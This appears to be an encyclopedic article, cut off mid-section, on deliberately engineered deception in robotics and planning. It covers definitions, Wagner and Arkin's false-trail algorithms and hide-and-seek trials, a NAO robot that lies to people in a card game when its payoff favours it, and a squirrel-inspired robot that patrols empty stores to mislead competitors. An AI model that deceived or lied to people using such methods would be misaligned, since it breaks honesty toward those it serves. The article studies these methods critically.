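# Deliberately engineered deception in robotics and automated planning

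## What does it mean to build a robot that deceives?

Since about 2009, a few researchers in robotics and automated planning have built robots and planning programs designed to mislead. The planning programs choose a route or a movement so that an observer will draw the wrong conclusion, or no conclusion.

In an early example, attackers are about to overrun a military base where a robot has two places to hide. The robot leaves muddy tracks to one and hides in the other, so a soldier who follows the tracks searches the wrong place. The robot is the deceiver and the soldier is the observer, whom Wagner and Arkin (2011) call the "mark". In *Acting Deceptively*, they used game theory to develop an algorithm for such situations. They tested it in 20 runs of hide-and-seek, according to Georgia Tech, their university.

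### What counts as deception

Wagner and Arkin call the robot's false trail deception, even though the robot says nothing and the tracks are real, because they use a broad definition. They took it from Bond and Robinson's work on how deception evolved in plants, animals and people, which defines deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". Communication here includes anything the observer can read, such as physical traces. The tracks are false because they point to a robot that isn't there, and the robot benefits because the soldier goes elsewhere. A false trail that one soldier ignores still counts, because the definition requires only that the communication "tends to" benefit the robot, and such trails usually do.

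The traditional definition of deception is narrower, requiring that someone intentionally cause a false belief. The philosopher James Mahon rejects six definitions, then repairs one of them. On the repaired version, deceiving is always intentional, the victim must acquire or keep a false belief, and the deceiver must know or truly believe that the belief is false. A trail that the soldier ignores fails this test. A trail that works may fail it too, because someone must intend to deceive and know that the belief is false. The designer can do both, but whether the robot's program can is a question about machine minds that an engineer would rather not have to settle first.

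Whether camouflage counts as deception depends on the definition. A moth coloured like bark intends nothing, so it deceives nobody on Mahon's definition, but Bond and Robinson count it as deceptive. Mottled paint on a robot has no intentions either, so on the narrow definition the only deceiver is the person who painted it. The broad definition puts the paint, the muddy tracks and a computed route in one class, and lets a researcher ask how well each of them works.

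A bird that looks at a camouflaged moth and sees bark may simply have failed to learn something, without coming to believe anything about moths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists as a live dispute whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or whether preventing true ones is enough. Much of the work on deceptive planning only prevents true beliefs, so if deception requires false belief, a good part of the field is about secrecy, or privacy, as some practitioners prefer to call it.

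A broad definition risks including too much, since a broken sensor also sends false signals. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* narrows the definition without referring to minds. It replaces "false belief" with a less accurate probability estimate, scored by the logarithm of the probability the receiver gives the truth, and "intentionally" with "to the sender's benefit". Suppose the soldier starts out giving each hiding place a probability of 0.5, and after seeing the tracks gives the correct one only 0.1. The signal is deceptive because the soldier's score falls from about −0.7 to −2.3 and the robot benefits. The essay keeps the benefit condition because it is concerned with communication that misleads systematically, which a one-off error does not. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use function instead of benefit, defining a deceptive state as one that has the function of causing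 misinformation. This suits robots fairly well, since a designer can usually say what a component is for.

Engineers have not agreed on a single definition. Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021), in *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, call an action deceptive if one can expect it to create a false belief in an observer. Their definition doesn't mention benefit. Tang, Javed and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, require false beliefs, a victim who stays oblivious, and an outcome that hurts the victim or helps the deceiver. "Belief" in such work generally means an estimate inside a mathematical model of the observer, which is much less than Mahon means by the word.

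None of these definitions depends on how the deceiver came to mislead. In deception by design, the designer specifies the deception through a rule, an algorithm or a term in the objective. Benke and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly gave their agents known tricks, copied from nature or supplied by human experts. Emergent deception arises without anyone specifying it, because training, evolution or play rewards it.

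### Showing the false and hiding the true

The most widely used division of deceptive methods comes from Barton Whaley, who studied examples from war and conjuring and also consulted con artists, poker players and football quarterbacks. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) summarises his theory that every deception has two parts, hiding what is real ("dissimulation") and showing what is false ("simulation", which here does not mean computer simulation). Whaley split each part into three forms. Hiding can work by masking, repackaging or dazzling, and showing by mimicking, inventing or decoying. Pairing a form of hiding with a form of showing gives nine combinations, and Whaley fitted every trick in an exhaustive list of magic tricks into one of them. The Council noted that it was still unknown whether independent judges would sort the tricks the same way.

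The robot in the mud shows something false and hides something true at the same time. Its tracks lead to a false hiding place, and it leaves none to its real one. If it left a second set of tracks to the real one, the deception would fail.

Planning researchers kept the distinction between showing the false and hiding the true, but mostly dropped the nine boxes. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017), which draws on Whaley and on J. Bowyer Bell's similar theory, illustrates the distinction with a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an enemy waits to learn where to send an assassin. The convoy can show the false by driving as if to a different destination. If that works, the assassin goes to the wrong place. Or it can hide the true by keeping to roads that would serve several destinations about equally well. The enemy then doesn't know where to send the assassin,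 but may still guess right.

Robots can also give a false impression of things other than their destination. *Robotic Strategic Behavior in Adversarial Environments* (Agmon, 2017) describes robots patrolling a fence against an intruder who can see only one stretch of it. The robots can move along that stretch exactly as a larger team would, so the intruder overestimates the team's size.

### Goals, costs and policies

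Path planning starts from a map of places, the links between them and a weight for each link, usually distance or travel time. The weight of a path is the sum of the weights of its links, and an optimal path between two places is one with the lowest total weight. The true goal is the place the agent is heading to, and a decoy goal is another place it could plausibly be heading to.

In goal recognition, the reverse problem, an observer sees part of a path and infers the goal. A common method is to assume that the agent is rational and will take the path that requires the least effort, or something near it. The observer then compares how much effort the agent has wasted under each possible goal. Suppose a bakery and a railway station each lie ten blocks from where a walker sets out. After four blocks, the walker is six blocks from the bakery and twelve from the station. The walker has wasted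 no effort if the goal is the bakery, but a trip to the station would now total sixteen blocks instead of ten, so the observer infers that the bakery is the more likely goal.

An observer who reasons like this and never suspects a trick is a naive observer, and most methods in this field exploit one. A walker who really wants the station creates a false impression by walking six extra blocks. Deception doesn't always require a longer route, though. Masters and Sardina point out that one path can be optimal for several goals at once, so an agent can take it without revealing which of those goals it is pursuing.

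A path is a fixed list of moves, so it is of limited use to a robot whose wheels may slip. Such a robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it might be in, or a probability for each action if the rule is random. The usual setting for policies is the Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Designers usually add a reward, a number the agent collects for reaching a state or taking an action, and look for the policy with the highest expected total. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses an MDP to model an agent that has to reach one of several potential goals while deceiving outside observers about which one it is.

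### Work before 2009

The mathematics of deception between machines predates deceptive robots. Hespanha, Ateşkan and Kızılocak (2000), in *Deception in Non-Cooperative Games with Partial Information*, analysed a game in which an attacker picks one of two targets and a defender divides three defence units between them. The attacker's penalty is 0 for striking an undefended target, c₁ if one unit guards it, c₂ if two do, and 1 if all three do. When neither side knows anything about the other's choice, both should randomise, and the attacker's expected penalty is the larger of 1/2 and (c₁ + c₂)/2. If c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.8, the defender puts two units at one target and one at the other, and the attacker's expected penalty is 0.65.

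Suppose the defender can now leave one unit visible. A deceptive defender displays the lone unit at the weak target and camouflages the pair at the strong one. A "naive" attacker avoids the target where it sees a unit and attacks the one guarded by the pair. A "counter-deception" attacker strikes where it sees the unit, and a "blind" attacker ignores what it sees. If the defender controls everything the attacker sees, a rational attacker can play blind, and the cost stays at 0.65 despite the display.

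Suppose the attacker's sensors are imperfect, detecting a displayed unit with probability p and a hidden one with probability q. The naive policy is sound as long as 1 − (1 − q)² ≥ p, meaning that the attacker is at least as likely to detect at least one of two hidden units as it is to detect one displayed unit. With q = 0.5, the left side is 0.75. If p is 0.6, the attacker can trust its sensors and reduce its cost to about 0.63. If p is 0.9, a naive attacker's cost against the deceptive layout would be about 0.67, so it does better to ignore the sensors, which gives a cost of 0.65. The defender's best policy in that case is to bluff about 62% of the time and hide everything the rest of the time.

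Deception made the attacker's surveillance worthless, but a rational attacker still did at least as well in every variant as one with no information. To make the attacker do worse than that, the deceiver needs an opponent who makes mistakes.

In *Application and Value of Deception*, a later chapter on the same games, Hespanha concluded that deception isn't purely human, because it occurs in the optimal play of strictly rational players who have no emotions to exploit. He also described a kind of deception that needs no hidden information. A player who can look further ahead can offer the opponent a move that looks good as far ahead as the opponent can see but later proves damaging. People used to beat early chess computers this way.

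*Randomized Path Planning with Deceptive Strategies* (Root, De Mot and Feron, 2005) applies the idea to aircraft. In its scenario, drones must scout a road for a convoy crossing a city full of enemy lookouts. If the lookouts see drones work along a road from one end to the other, they know where to set an ambush. The planner therefore cuts the true road and several decoy roads into fragments, assigns the fragments to the drones at random, and shuffles the order and direction of flight. It generates many such plans, discards any that exceed the drones' battery life or bring drones over the same crossing too close together, and keeps the plan in which the time of a sighting is least correlated with its position along the road. In one ten-second run for two drones, it produced 665,811 candidates, of which 6,279 passed both checks. The chosen plan had a correlation of 0.19, where 1 would mean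 an orderly sweep.

Root and colleagues then flew such plans with two autonomous helicopters over a field of 160 by 110 metres, and the aircraft followed their waypoints closely. The flights showed that the planner was fast enough for real use. No lookout tried to guess the road, so the flights did not test the deception. The argument that the plans would deceive a lookout rested on reasoning from a toy map with four road segments.

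In *Recognizing Deception in Trajectories*, Jian, Matsuka and Nickerson (2006) studied how people disguise a route by asking 25 graduate students to draw routes with pencil and paper. They later excluded two students whose answers were illegible. Each sheet showed a starting point, a target and two decoys. On some sheets the students drew the route they would normally take, and on others a route that would not reveal the target. The normal routes were nearly straight lines, while the deceptive ones ranged widely over the page.

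Three researchers coded the drawings for 38 features, including sudden turns, U-turns, loops around a decoy and straight runs to a decoy. These features describe shape and are not separate strategies, since one drawing could have many of them. In three of the four layouts, the most common feature was an initial move away from the target, at rates between 0.72 and 0.80. The students' comments fit Whaley's division fairly well. One student pretended to attack a decoy and swerved at the last minute, which is an example of showing the false. Another tried to confuse by "basically doodling lines all over the place".

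The observer in this experiment was imaginary, so the experiment could not show which routes would fool a real one. Jian and colleagues concluded instead that a route can reveal the intention to deceive, and they acknowledged that some of the drawings looked blatantly suspicious. In *Towards deceptive intention*, Jian, Matsuka and colleagues (2006) gave 33 people a similar test in which they also had to avoid looking suspicious. Most of the participants thought that avoiding suspicion mattered more than deceiving the observer.

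## How can a robot decide when and how to mislead a pursuer?

Before a robot hiding from a soldier lays a false trail, it must decide whether deception would help it in this situation and choose a trail that this particular soldier will notice and believe. Wagner and Arkin wrote an algorithm for each decision. They intended them for a robot that deceives only occasionally, since a robot built for covert work might deceive constantly and many others never should.

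Both algorithms rest on the thesis that a deceiver needs specific knowledge of its observer. Wagner and Arkin argue that this knowledge can be tacit, in response to the apparent counterexample of camouflage. A grasshopper that looks like mossy rock may be unaware of its predators, but its colouring suits their eyes and would do nothing against a robot that relied on infrared. This broad version of the thesis is hard to refute, since any trick that works must fit its observer somehow. It also has to cover the robots that Floreano and colleagues evolved, which sent deceptive signals with little or no planning. The experiments can test the narrower claim that a robot chooses better tricks when it has a model of the observer and uses it.

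### Measuring dependence and conflict

Both algorithms start from an outcome matrix, with the robot's possible actions as columns and the observer's as rows. Each cell gives the rewards minus costs that the robot and the observer would each receive from that pair of actions. Game theorists use the same matrix to work out what perfectly rational players would do. The social psychologists Kelley and Thibaut, who developed interdependence theory, used it to describe what kind of situation two people are in, without assuming that they are rational.

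The theory was first used in robotics to make robots more helpful. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, simulated a chemical spill where one robot could clean up hazards while a person steered another robot to rescue victims. In one version, neither robot could achieve anything unless both chose the same task. The pair rescued ten more victims in 30 trials when the autonomous robot analysed the matrix than when it considered only its own outcomes.

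Two measurements from that analysis matter for deception. Interdependence runs from 0 to 1 and gives the extent to which the robot's outcome depends on what the observer does. Correspondence runs from −1 to 1 and gives the extent to which the two sides' interests agree. To calculate them, the robot splits the variation in its outcomes into three parts:

- O is the change in its average outcome when it switches its own action.
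- P is the change in its average outcome when the observer switches action.
- J is the difference between its average outcome when the two choices match and when they don't.

Interdependence is (P² + J²) / (O² + P² + J²), the share of the variation that involves the observer. Correspondence compares the robot's three numbers with the observer's. When both sides face the same payoffs, as in all the textbook cases below, correspondence simplifies to (2OP + J²) / (O² + P² + J²).

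In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a robot and an observer each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 8 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 12. The robot averages 4 when it cooperates and 8 when it refuses, so O is −4. It averages 10 when the observer cooperates and 2 when the observer refuses, so P is 8. It averages 6 whether their choices match or differ, so J is 0. Interdependence is then 64/80, or 0.8, which means the robot depends heavily on the observer. Correspondence is −64/80, or −0.8, which means their interests conflict.

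### The test for when to deceive

Wagner and Arkin derive their test from the two elements of Bond and Robinson's definition, falsehood and benefit. A robot needs falsehood only if its interests conflict with the observer's, since otherwise the truth would benefit both. It can benefit from changing the observer's behaviour only if that behaviour affects it. Deception is therefore warranted when interdependence is above a threshold k₁ and correspondence is below a threshold k₂. The designer sets both thresholds for the application. Wagner and Arkin used k₁ = 0.49 and k₂ = −0.33 in their examples.

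"Warranted" here means that deception might benefit the robot, not that it would be morally right, a question the two wanted discussed publicly. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the robot can deceive anyone, because it still needs a false signal that it can produce and that would influence the observer in its favor.

They applied the test to five standard situations. The table gives the robot's payoffs, which are the same as the observer's with the roles reversed.

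| Situation | Both cooperate | Only the observer cooperates | Only the robot cooperates | Neither cooperates | Interdependence | Correspondence | Passes the test? | Published verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No |
| Competitive | 6 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Trust | 12 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | No |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes | Yes |
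| Chicken | 8 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | No | Yes/No |

Most of the verdicts match common sense, since teammates seldom deceive each other and poker players often do. However, the Competitive situation only just passes. Its interdependence is 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.51 the robot would have been honest in a contest where every gain for one side is a loss for the other.

Trust and Chicken have the same coordinates but different verdicts. In Trust, both players do best by cooperating, but each would rather refuse if the other refuses. In Chicken, each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and the result is disastrous if both choose the risky one. O is 0 and P is 8 in both situations. J is 4 in Trust, where players benefit from matching each other's actions, and −4 in Chicken, where they don't. The formulas only square J or multiply it by the other player's J, so the minus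 sign disappears and the robot cannot tell the two situations apart.

Chicken and Trust both have a correspondence of 0.2, so both should get a "no". Wagner and Arkin call Chicken a borderline case because its result depends on the payoffs, and deception becomes warranted if the risky action has a much higher payoff than the safe one. Indeed, changing the payoffs in the Chicken row to 8, 16, 1 and 0 would lower correspondence to about −0.37, and the situation would pass the test. But the result for Trust also depends on the payoffs. Payoffs of 12, 11, 0 and 8 still make a Trust situation, and its correspondence is about −0.36, so it passes too. The published "no" for Trust and "yes/no" for Chicken therefore reflect Wagner and Arkin's sense of how people behave in such situations more than they reflect the test. They describe the whole comparison as preliminary and say that only psychological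 experiments could establish whether the test picks the situations in which people deceive.

Before a robot can decide when and how to mislead a pursuer, it needs a matrix of each side's possible actions and the value each places on the outcomes. In *Creating and Using Matrix Representations of Social Interaction*, Wagner (2009) has the robot fill in this matrix from a model of its partner and a similar model of itself. The partner model contains features for recognising the partner, a list of the partner's possible actions, and the value the partner places on each outcome. The robot uses the matrix to predict what the partner will do, then corrects any errors in the model after each encounter. Its library of partner models begins with a copy of its model of itself, so it assumes the first stranger it meets is a robot like itself. This is a poor guess about a pursuer, and a hiding robot may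 not get many encounters in which to improve it. In the deception experiments, the researchers supplied the payoffs, so the robots did not have to learn that the pursuer was an opponent.

### A thousand random situations

To estimate the test's value, Wagner and Arkin filled 1,000 matrices with random numbers and had two simulated players choose actions from each. In the control condition, neither player deceived the other, and both sought their own highest outcome. In the other conditions, the deceiver ran the test on each matrix. When a matrix passed, the deceiver chose from the true matrix while the observer chose from a false one. The deception worked every time in one condition and 80% of the time in another.

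Of the 1,000 situations, 191 passed the test. The deceiver's average outcome was significantly higher than in the control condition, both when deception always worked and when it worked only 80% of the time. All of the gain came from the situations that passed.

The researchers admit that the experiment may look trivial, since benefit is part of their definition of deception, but defend it as a way to measure how large the benefit is and how fast it shrinks when some attempts fail. However, they assumed the success rates of 100% and 80%. The simulation included no tracks or sensors, so it shows how much a robot would benefit from successful deception but doesn't test whether a robot could deceive a pursuer.

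The honest player in the control condition was also slightly less cautious than it could have been. Wagner and Arkin's earlier study of random matrices had compared nine simple ways of choosing an action. When the robot depended heavily on a partner whose interests conflicted with its own, the best was to pick the action whose worst result was least bad. This cautious strategy earned 14.79 on average, against 14.27 for going after the highest outcome. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a cautious player would have been the natural comparison for the deceiver, because an honest robot can fall back on caution in the same situations.

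### Choosing a false trail

Suppose a robot has passed the test and decided to hide in the left of three corridors. The seeker gets +10 for finding the robot and −10 for searching the wrong corridor, and the robot's payoffs have the opposite signs. The true matrix, which describes what would really happen and is known only to the robot, gives the seeker +10 for searching left and −10 for searching the centre or the right.

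The algorithm next works out what the robot should try to make the seeker believe. It finds the seeker's action that is worst for the robot, which is searching left, then subtracts 20 from the seeker's payoff for that action and adds 20 to the payoffs for the other two. In this induced matrix, searching left is worth −10 and searching the centre or right is worth +10, so a seeker who believed the matrix would search the centre or right. The designer chooses the amounts to add and subtract, but Wagner and Arkin warn that if they are too large, none of the signals available to the robot could produce the intended belief.

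The robot then searches its possible false communications for the one that would give the seeker a matrix closest to the induced one. For each, it predicts how the seeker's beliefs would change and what matrix would result. The researchers first measured closeness cell by cell, but this gave weight to differences that would not affect where the seeker went, so they switched to comparing the seeker's average payoff for each corridor. Finally, the robot produces the signal and hides. The signal must come before the seeker commits to a corridor.

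The hard part is predicting what the seeker will believe. The robot does this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. In the example, the cause is the hider's location, and the effects are a heat signature, a sound and a set of tracks, each of which may point left, centre or right. A seeker sees the effects and infers the location. Before planting any clues, the robot does the same calculation to predict what the seeker would believe on seeing them.

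In the paper's worked example, all three clues point right, and the network gives a probability of 0.931 that the hider is on the right and 0.0345 each for the left and the centre. Bayes' rule gives these figures if the three corridors are equally likely at first and each clue is three times as likely to point to the true corridor as to either of the others. Three such clues favour the right over each alternative by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, so the probability of the right is 27/(27 + 1 + 1), or 0.931. On the same assumptions, one clue alone would give 0.6.

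The robot multiplies the seeker's payoffs by these probabilities. Searching right is worth about 8.6 to the seeker (9.31 for probably finding the robot, minus 0.345 for each of the two other places it might be), while searching left or centre is worth about −9.3. The robot can therefore expect the seeker to go right, which is the wrong place if the robot is hiding on the left. Three clues pointing to the centre would have worked equally well.

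This prediction applies only to a naive observer. Wagner and Arkin recognise that the seeker might know that mud trails are fake, the hider might know that the seeker knows, and so on indefinitely, but their network covers only the start of that sequence. A false trail could even help a seeker who suspected a trick. By avoiding the corridor the clues pointed to and picking one of the other two, the seeker would find the robot half the time, compared with a third of the time if it ignored the clues.

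The algorithm also plans only one deception at a time. Benke and colleagues observe that it uses a known matrix and a known model of the opponent to pick the communication with the best result for a single action. They therefore consider it unsuitable for simulating strategic deceptions such as the Trojan Horse and Operation Mincemeat.

### Hide-and-seek in simulation

Hide-and-seek meets the test for deception about as clearly as possible, since a version with two corridors has an interdependence of 1 and a correspondence of −1, the extreme values on both scales. Wagner and Arkin simulated a version with three corridors to test their thesis that knowledge of the observer makes deception work better.

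The seeker could search only one corridor. It could have any combination of vision, hearing and infrared sensors, including none, which makes eight types of seeker. The hider could plant tracks, a sound or a heat signature in a corridor of its choice, and only a seeker with the matching sensor would notice. Before hiding, it could ask the seeker up to three questions of the form "Do you have an infrared sensor?", and the seeker always answered honestly. Real pursuers are less likely to do so, and the researchers suggest that a robot might instead look for a camera or a microphone on its pursuer, but building that ability was beyond the scope of their work.

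The hider escaped in 78% of runs when it asked no questions and in 95% when it asked all three. A seeker that picks a corridor at random will miss the hider two times in three, so the baseline escape rate is 67%. Seekers without sensors missed at about that rate.

The paper reports 30 runs for each number of questions, but there were probably 240, with 30 for each of the eight types of seeker. A rate of 78% is impossible with 30 runs, since 23 successes would be 77% and 24 would be 80%. The usual 95% confidence intervals for 30 runs would also be about ±15 percentage points around 78% and ±8 around 95%, whereas the paper reports ±5 and ±3, which match 240 runs. A rise from 78% to 95% would be borderline with 30 runs in each condition, but with 240 it is very unlikely to be chance.

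Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the rise, assuming that a seeker always follows a clue it can detect and otherwise guesses. A hider that knows nothing about the seeker and plants one clue of a random kind will fool half of the eight seeker types, because each sensor appears in four of them. It also escapes from two-thirds of the rest, for a total of 83%. A hider that knows which sensors the seeker has can fool every type except the one with no sensors, which brings the total to 96%. The measured rates were close to these, at 78% and 95%.

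The experiment supports a modest form of the thesis, that knowing what an observer can perceive helps a robot mislead it, because a clue has no effect unless the observer notices it. The hider learned nothing in these runs about what the seeker believed or how suspicious it was, although a person's beliefs and suspicions are usually what make deceiving them difficult. Wagner and Arkin concede that the result may appear trivial, but they value it as evidence linking deception to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want.

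### Hide-and-seek with real robots

For the physical experiment, the researchers used the Rovio, a small wheeled robot with a webcam, as both hider and seeker. Blue, red and green markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and the hider tended to knock some of them over as it drove past. The fallen markers represented the muddy tracks.

The hider first drove to each place ten times and recorded which markers fell. On the way to the left, it knocked over the blue marker eight times and the red one five times. On the way to the centre, it knocked over only the red marker every time. On the way to the right, it usually hit nothing. The seeker made its own ten trips to each place and learned slightly different odds. In the paper's example, if only the red marker has fallen, the probability that the hider went to the centre is 0.94. That figure actually follows from the seeker's odds,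 and the hider's own trips give about 0.85, but the centre is the most likely destination in both cases.

To deceive the seeker, the hider set off towards a decoy location, knocked over the markers on that route, and changed course once it was past them. The seeker looked at the markers through its camera and went to the most likely hiding place. It chose the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials.

In all five failures, the hider left the wrong pattern of markers. In two of them it tried to signal the centre but missed the red marker, which it had hit on all ten practice trips. In the other three it accidentally hit a marker that gave away its real hiding place. It also left the wrong pattern in two more trials, but the seeker still happened to go to the wrong place. In the other 13 trials, the hider produced the pattern it intended, and the seeker went to the wrong place every time.

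The hider's 15 successes in 20 trials could easily be luck, since a seeker guessing at random would miss the hider at least that often about 30% of the time. The 13 trials with the correct pattern are stronger evidence, because a guessing seeker would go wrong 13 times in a row only about once in 200 attempts. However, a hider that left no traces would also force the seeker to guess, and would escape 67% of the time without deceiving anyone. The hider that left false trails escaped only slightly more often, in 75% of trials.

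This hider could not avoid leaving tracks, though, so a fairer baseline is a Rovio that drives straight to its hiding place, knocking over markers that usually point to where it is. Wagner and Arkin did not run that comparison, but their published odds allow an estimate. If each marker falls independently and the seeker always goes to the place it rates most likely, it would find this honest hider about 80% of the time on the left, every time in the centre and about 82% of the time on the right. The hider would escape about 13% of the time overall, or two or three times in 20 trials. Its chance of escaping 15 times in 20 would be less than one in a billion.

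Deception thus greatly helped a robot that could not avoid leaving a trail, and it failed mainly because of driving errors. Based on the practice trips, the hider should have succeeded at least 18 times in 20, because a false pattern should have led the seeker to the hider's true location no more than one time in ten. Georgia Tech's announcement of the work, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, named the US Office of Naval Research as the funder. In it, Wagner said the results "weren't perfect" but showed real robots learning and using deceptive signals in a noisy environment.

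### Why there was no control algorithm

Wagner and Arkin deliberately did not compare their algorithm with another method of deception in the hide-and-seek experiments. A deceiver's success depends partly on its opponent, so a high score may only mean that the seeker was easy to fool. They argued that comparing the algorithm with a rival would add a similar problem. The field was new and had no established measures, and even a statistically significant win might only show that they had picked a weak rival.

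Neither side could learn from one round to the next, which kept the experiment from becoming a contest between learning programs. The simulated seekers also had different sensors, so that no single trick would work on all of them.

The researchers' argument is reasonable for rival deceivers, but it doesn't apply to a hider that leaves honest tracks. Such a hider is the same robot with the algorithm switched off, driving straight to its hiding place, so nobody could accuse them of choosing a weak competitor. Twenty more trials with the same two robots would have been enough for the comparison. The experiments also left out the decision about when to deceive. Every round was hide-and-seek, which always passes the test for whether to deceive, so no robot met a situation in which it should have recognised that honesty was better.

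### From false tracks to spoken lies

Wagner's chapter *Lies and Deception* later extended the approach to speech. It defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows to be false. A white lie told to spare someone's feelings is not deception under Bond and Robinson's definition, because it benefits the listener and not the speaker.

In a card game, a small humanoid robot called NAO looked at a playing card and a person guessed whether it was red or black. The robot then announced whether the guess was right, without having to show the card. The person gained 10 points if the robot said the guess was right and lost 10 if it said the guess was wrong. The robot's score rose and fell with the person's in the cooperative version, and moved in the opposite direction in the competitive version. Wagner also made the robot either egoistic, choosing the announcement that was best for itself, or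 altruistic, choosing the one that was best for the person.

Each of the four combinations ran for 20 rounds. The egoistic robot in the competitive game lied whenever the person guessed correctly and told the truth whenever the person was wrong. In the other three combinations, the robot lied only when the person was wrong, so the person was always told the guess was right. The robot had no concept of a lie and said something untrue when that option had the higher payoff in its matrix. Since the behaviour follows directly from the payoffs, the rounds mainly confirm that the program worked on a real robot.

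A second game made lying risky by letting the person challenge the announcement. The robot lost 20 points if the person caught it in a lie. People in orange prisoners' uniforms challenged 80% of the time and people in green doctors' uniforms 20%, but the robot didn't know this at the start. Under each of three conditions, it played 24 rounds, six with each of four people. When it assumed everyone challenged half the time, it lied in every round and finished with −240 points. When it learned each person's habits from scratch, it lied in half the rounds against frequent challengers and finished with −220. When it also learned to associate uniforms with habits, it lied to the frequent challengers a quarter of the time and finished with −160. All the scores are negative because Wagner arranged for the person to guess correctly in every round.

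This game comes closer than hide-and-seek to testing whether a deceiver needs a model of its observer. The robot learned how people were likely to behave instead of which sensors they had, and a control condition used no model. The test was small. Over twelve rounds, lying half the time instead of a quarter of the time means only three more lies. The better model helped mainly because the robot could learn from it when not to lie. Against people who rarely challenged it, the robot lied in 92% of rounds with either kind of learning, compared with 100% without learning.

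## What did the squirrel-inspired robot do, and why did it work?

Wagner and Arkin's robots chose a false signal by predicting what their observer would notice or do. Arkin's laboratory then designed a deceptive robot that makes no such predictions. Shim and Arkin's *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012) describes how it stores items in several places and patrols those places. When it sees a competitor, it visits empty places instead. Shim and Arkin based the robot on a study of grey squirrels, although the squirrels in that study seem to have behaved differently.

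### What grey squirrels do

Grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time across home ranges of up to seven acres, so they cannot watch all their stores at once. *Baffling the Bandits* (Newman, 2008) reports that, by some estimates, certain squirrels lose as much as a quarter of their stored food to other squirrels. Newman interviewed Michael Steele and Sylvia Halkin, two of the biologists behind *Cache Protection Strategies of a Scatter-Hoarding Rodent* (2008), the study that Shim and Arkin cite.

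In Pennsylvania, Steele saw squirrels hold a nut in their teeth, dig a hole and vigorously cover the empty hole. Some did this several times before burying the nut. Halkin's squirrels in Connecticut usually buried the nut first, then moved away and pulled leaves or soil over another spot, sometimes without digging there. Squirrels given acorns covered empty sites about 13% of the time in Pennsylvania and 22% in Connecticut.

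In Steele's study, people watched squirrels bury acorns and then searched for them. When the squirrels had covered empty sites, the searchers found only one acorn in ten, and successful searches took more than twice as long as after a simple burial. Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels* reports that squirrels tended to respond to human thieves by covering empty holes, hiding nuts out of view or eating them on the spot. A squirrel that can smell a buried nut might be harder to fool than a human searcher.

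Shim and Arkin attribute a different behaviour to the same study. In their account, a squirrel patrols its stores to check on the food, and visits several empty storage sites if a competitor is nearby. IEEE Spectrum and Shim's *Bio-inspired Robot Deception* repeat this version.

The difference appears to be real, because Steele and Halkin both describe something a squirrel does while burying a nut, and neither mentions a patrol. *Gray Squirrels and Acorns* (2015) quotes the study's list of defences against theft: covering empty sites, storing nuts where observers can't see or reach them, and eating them. The closest match to the robot is the Connecticut squirrel that walks away from a buried nut and covers a bare patch of ground. Squirrels return to their real stores, but Steele suggests that digging up and moving the food may refresh their memory of where it is.

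The evidence that covering empty holes protects a nut is therefore only weak evidence that patrolling empty sites would protect a store. Biologists also disagree about when squirrels dig holes they don't use. In *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014) counted how often fox squirrels, a related species, started digging and then moved on with the nut. The average was 2.47 times per buried nut in summer, when food was scarce, and 1.84 in autumn. They found no clear effect of having other squirrels nearby, and they note that earlier studies of competition gave inconsistent results. The squirrels may have abandoned these digs only because they wanted a better spot. That explanation works less well for the grey squirrels, which covered their empty holes, because a squirrel that has rejected a site has no obvious reason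 to cover it.

### How the robot guards its stores

The robot runs on a finite-state machine, a set of behaviours with triggers that switch it from one to another. It first wanders in search of items. When it finds an item, it picks it up, chooses a storage place according to probabilities its designers set in advance, and drops the item there. Once any storage place holds enough items, the robot stops collecting and starts to patrol.

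On a true patrol, it chooses its next stop at random but favours the fuller stores. The probability of going from store i to store j is the number of items in j divided by the total number of items in all the stores except i. Shim and Arkin's example has stores of 10, 1 and 1 items, called A, B and C here:

| Robot's position | Probability of going to A | Probability of going to B | Probability of going to C |
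|---|---|---|---|
| Start of patrol | 10/12 = 0.83 | 1/12 = 0.08 | 1/12 = 0.08 |
| A (10 items) | – | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| B (1 item) | 10/11 = 0.91 | – | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| C (1 item) | 10/11 = 0.91 | 1/11 = 0.09 | – |

The robot waits at each store for one second per item. Over a long patrol, it makes only 48% of its visits to A, because it must always leave A for another store. But each visit to A lasts ten seconds, so the robot spends 90% of its waiting time there, and an observer who timed the visits could tell that A was the store most worth robbing.

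When the robot detects a competitor, it switches to a false patrol of the empty places. It chooses among them with equal probability because Shim and Arkin had no data on how squirrels choose. A wait of one second per item would be zero at an empty place, so the designers had to set the length of these stops separately. *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (Shim and Arkin, 2014) describes a later version of the robot that returns to its true patrol when it can no longer see the competitor.

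### Why the competitor was fooled

The competitor in the simulation is another robot. It wanders until it sees the squirrel robot, then times how long the squirrel robot stays in one place. If the stop lasts longer than a threshold, the competitor treats the place as a store and goes there to steal. Otherwise it resumes wandering.

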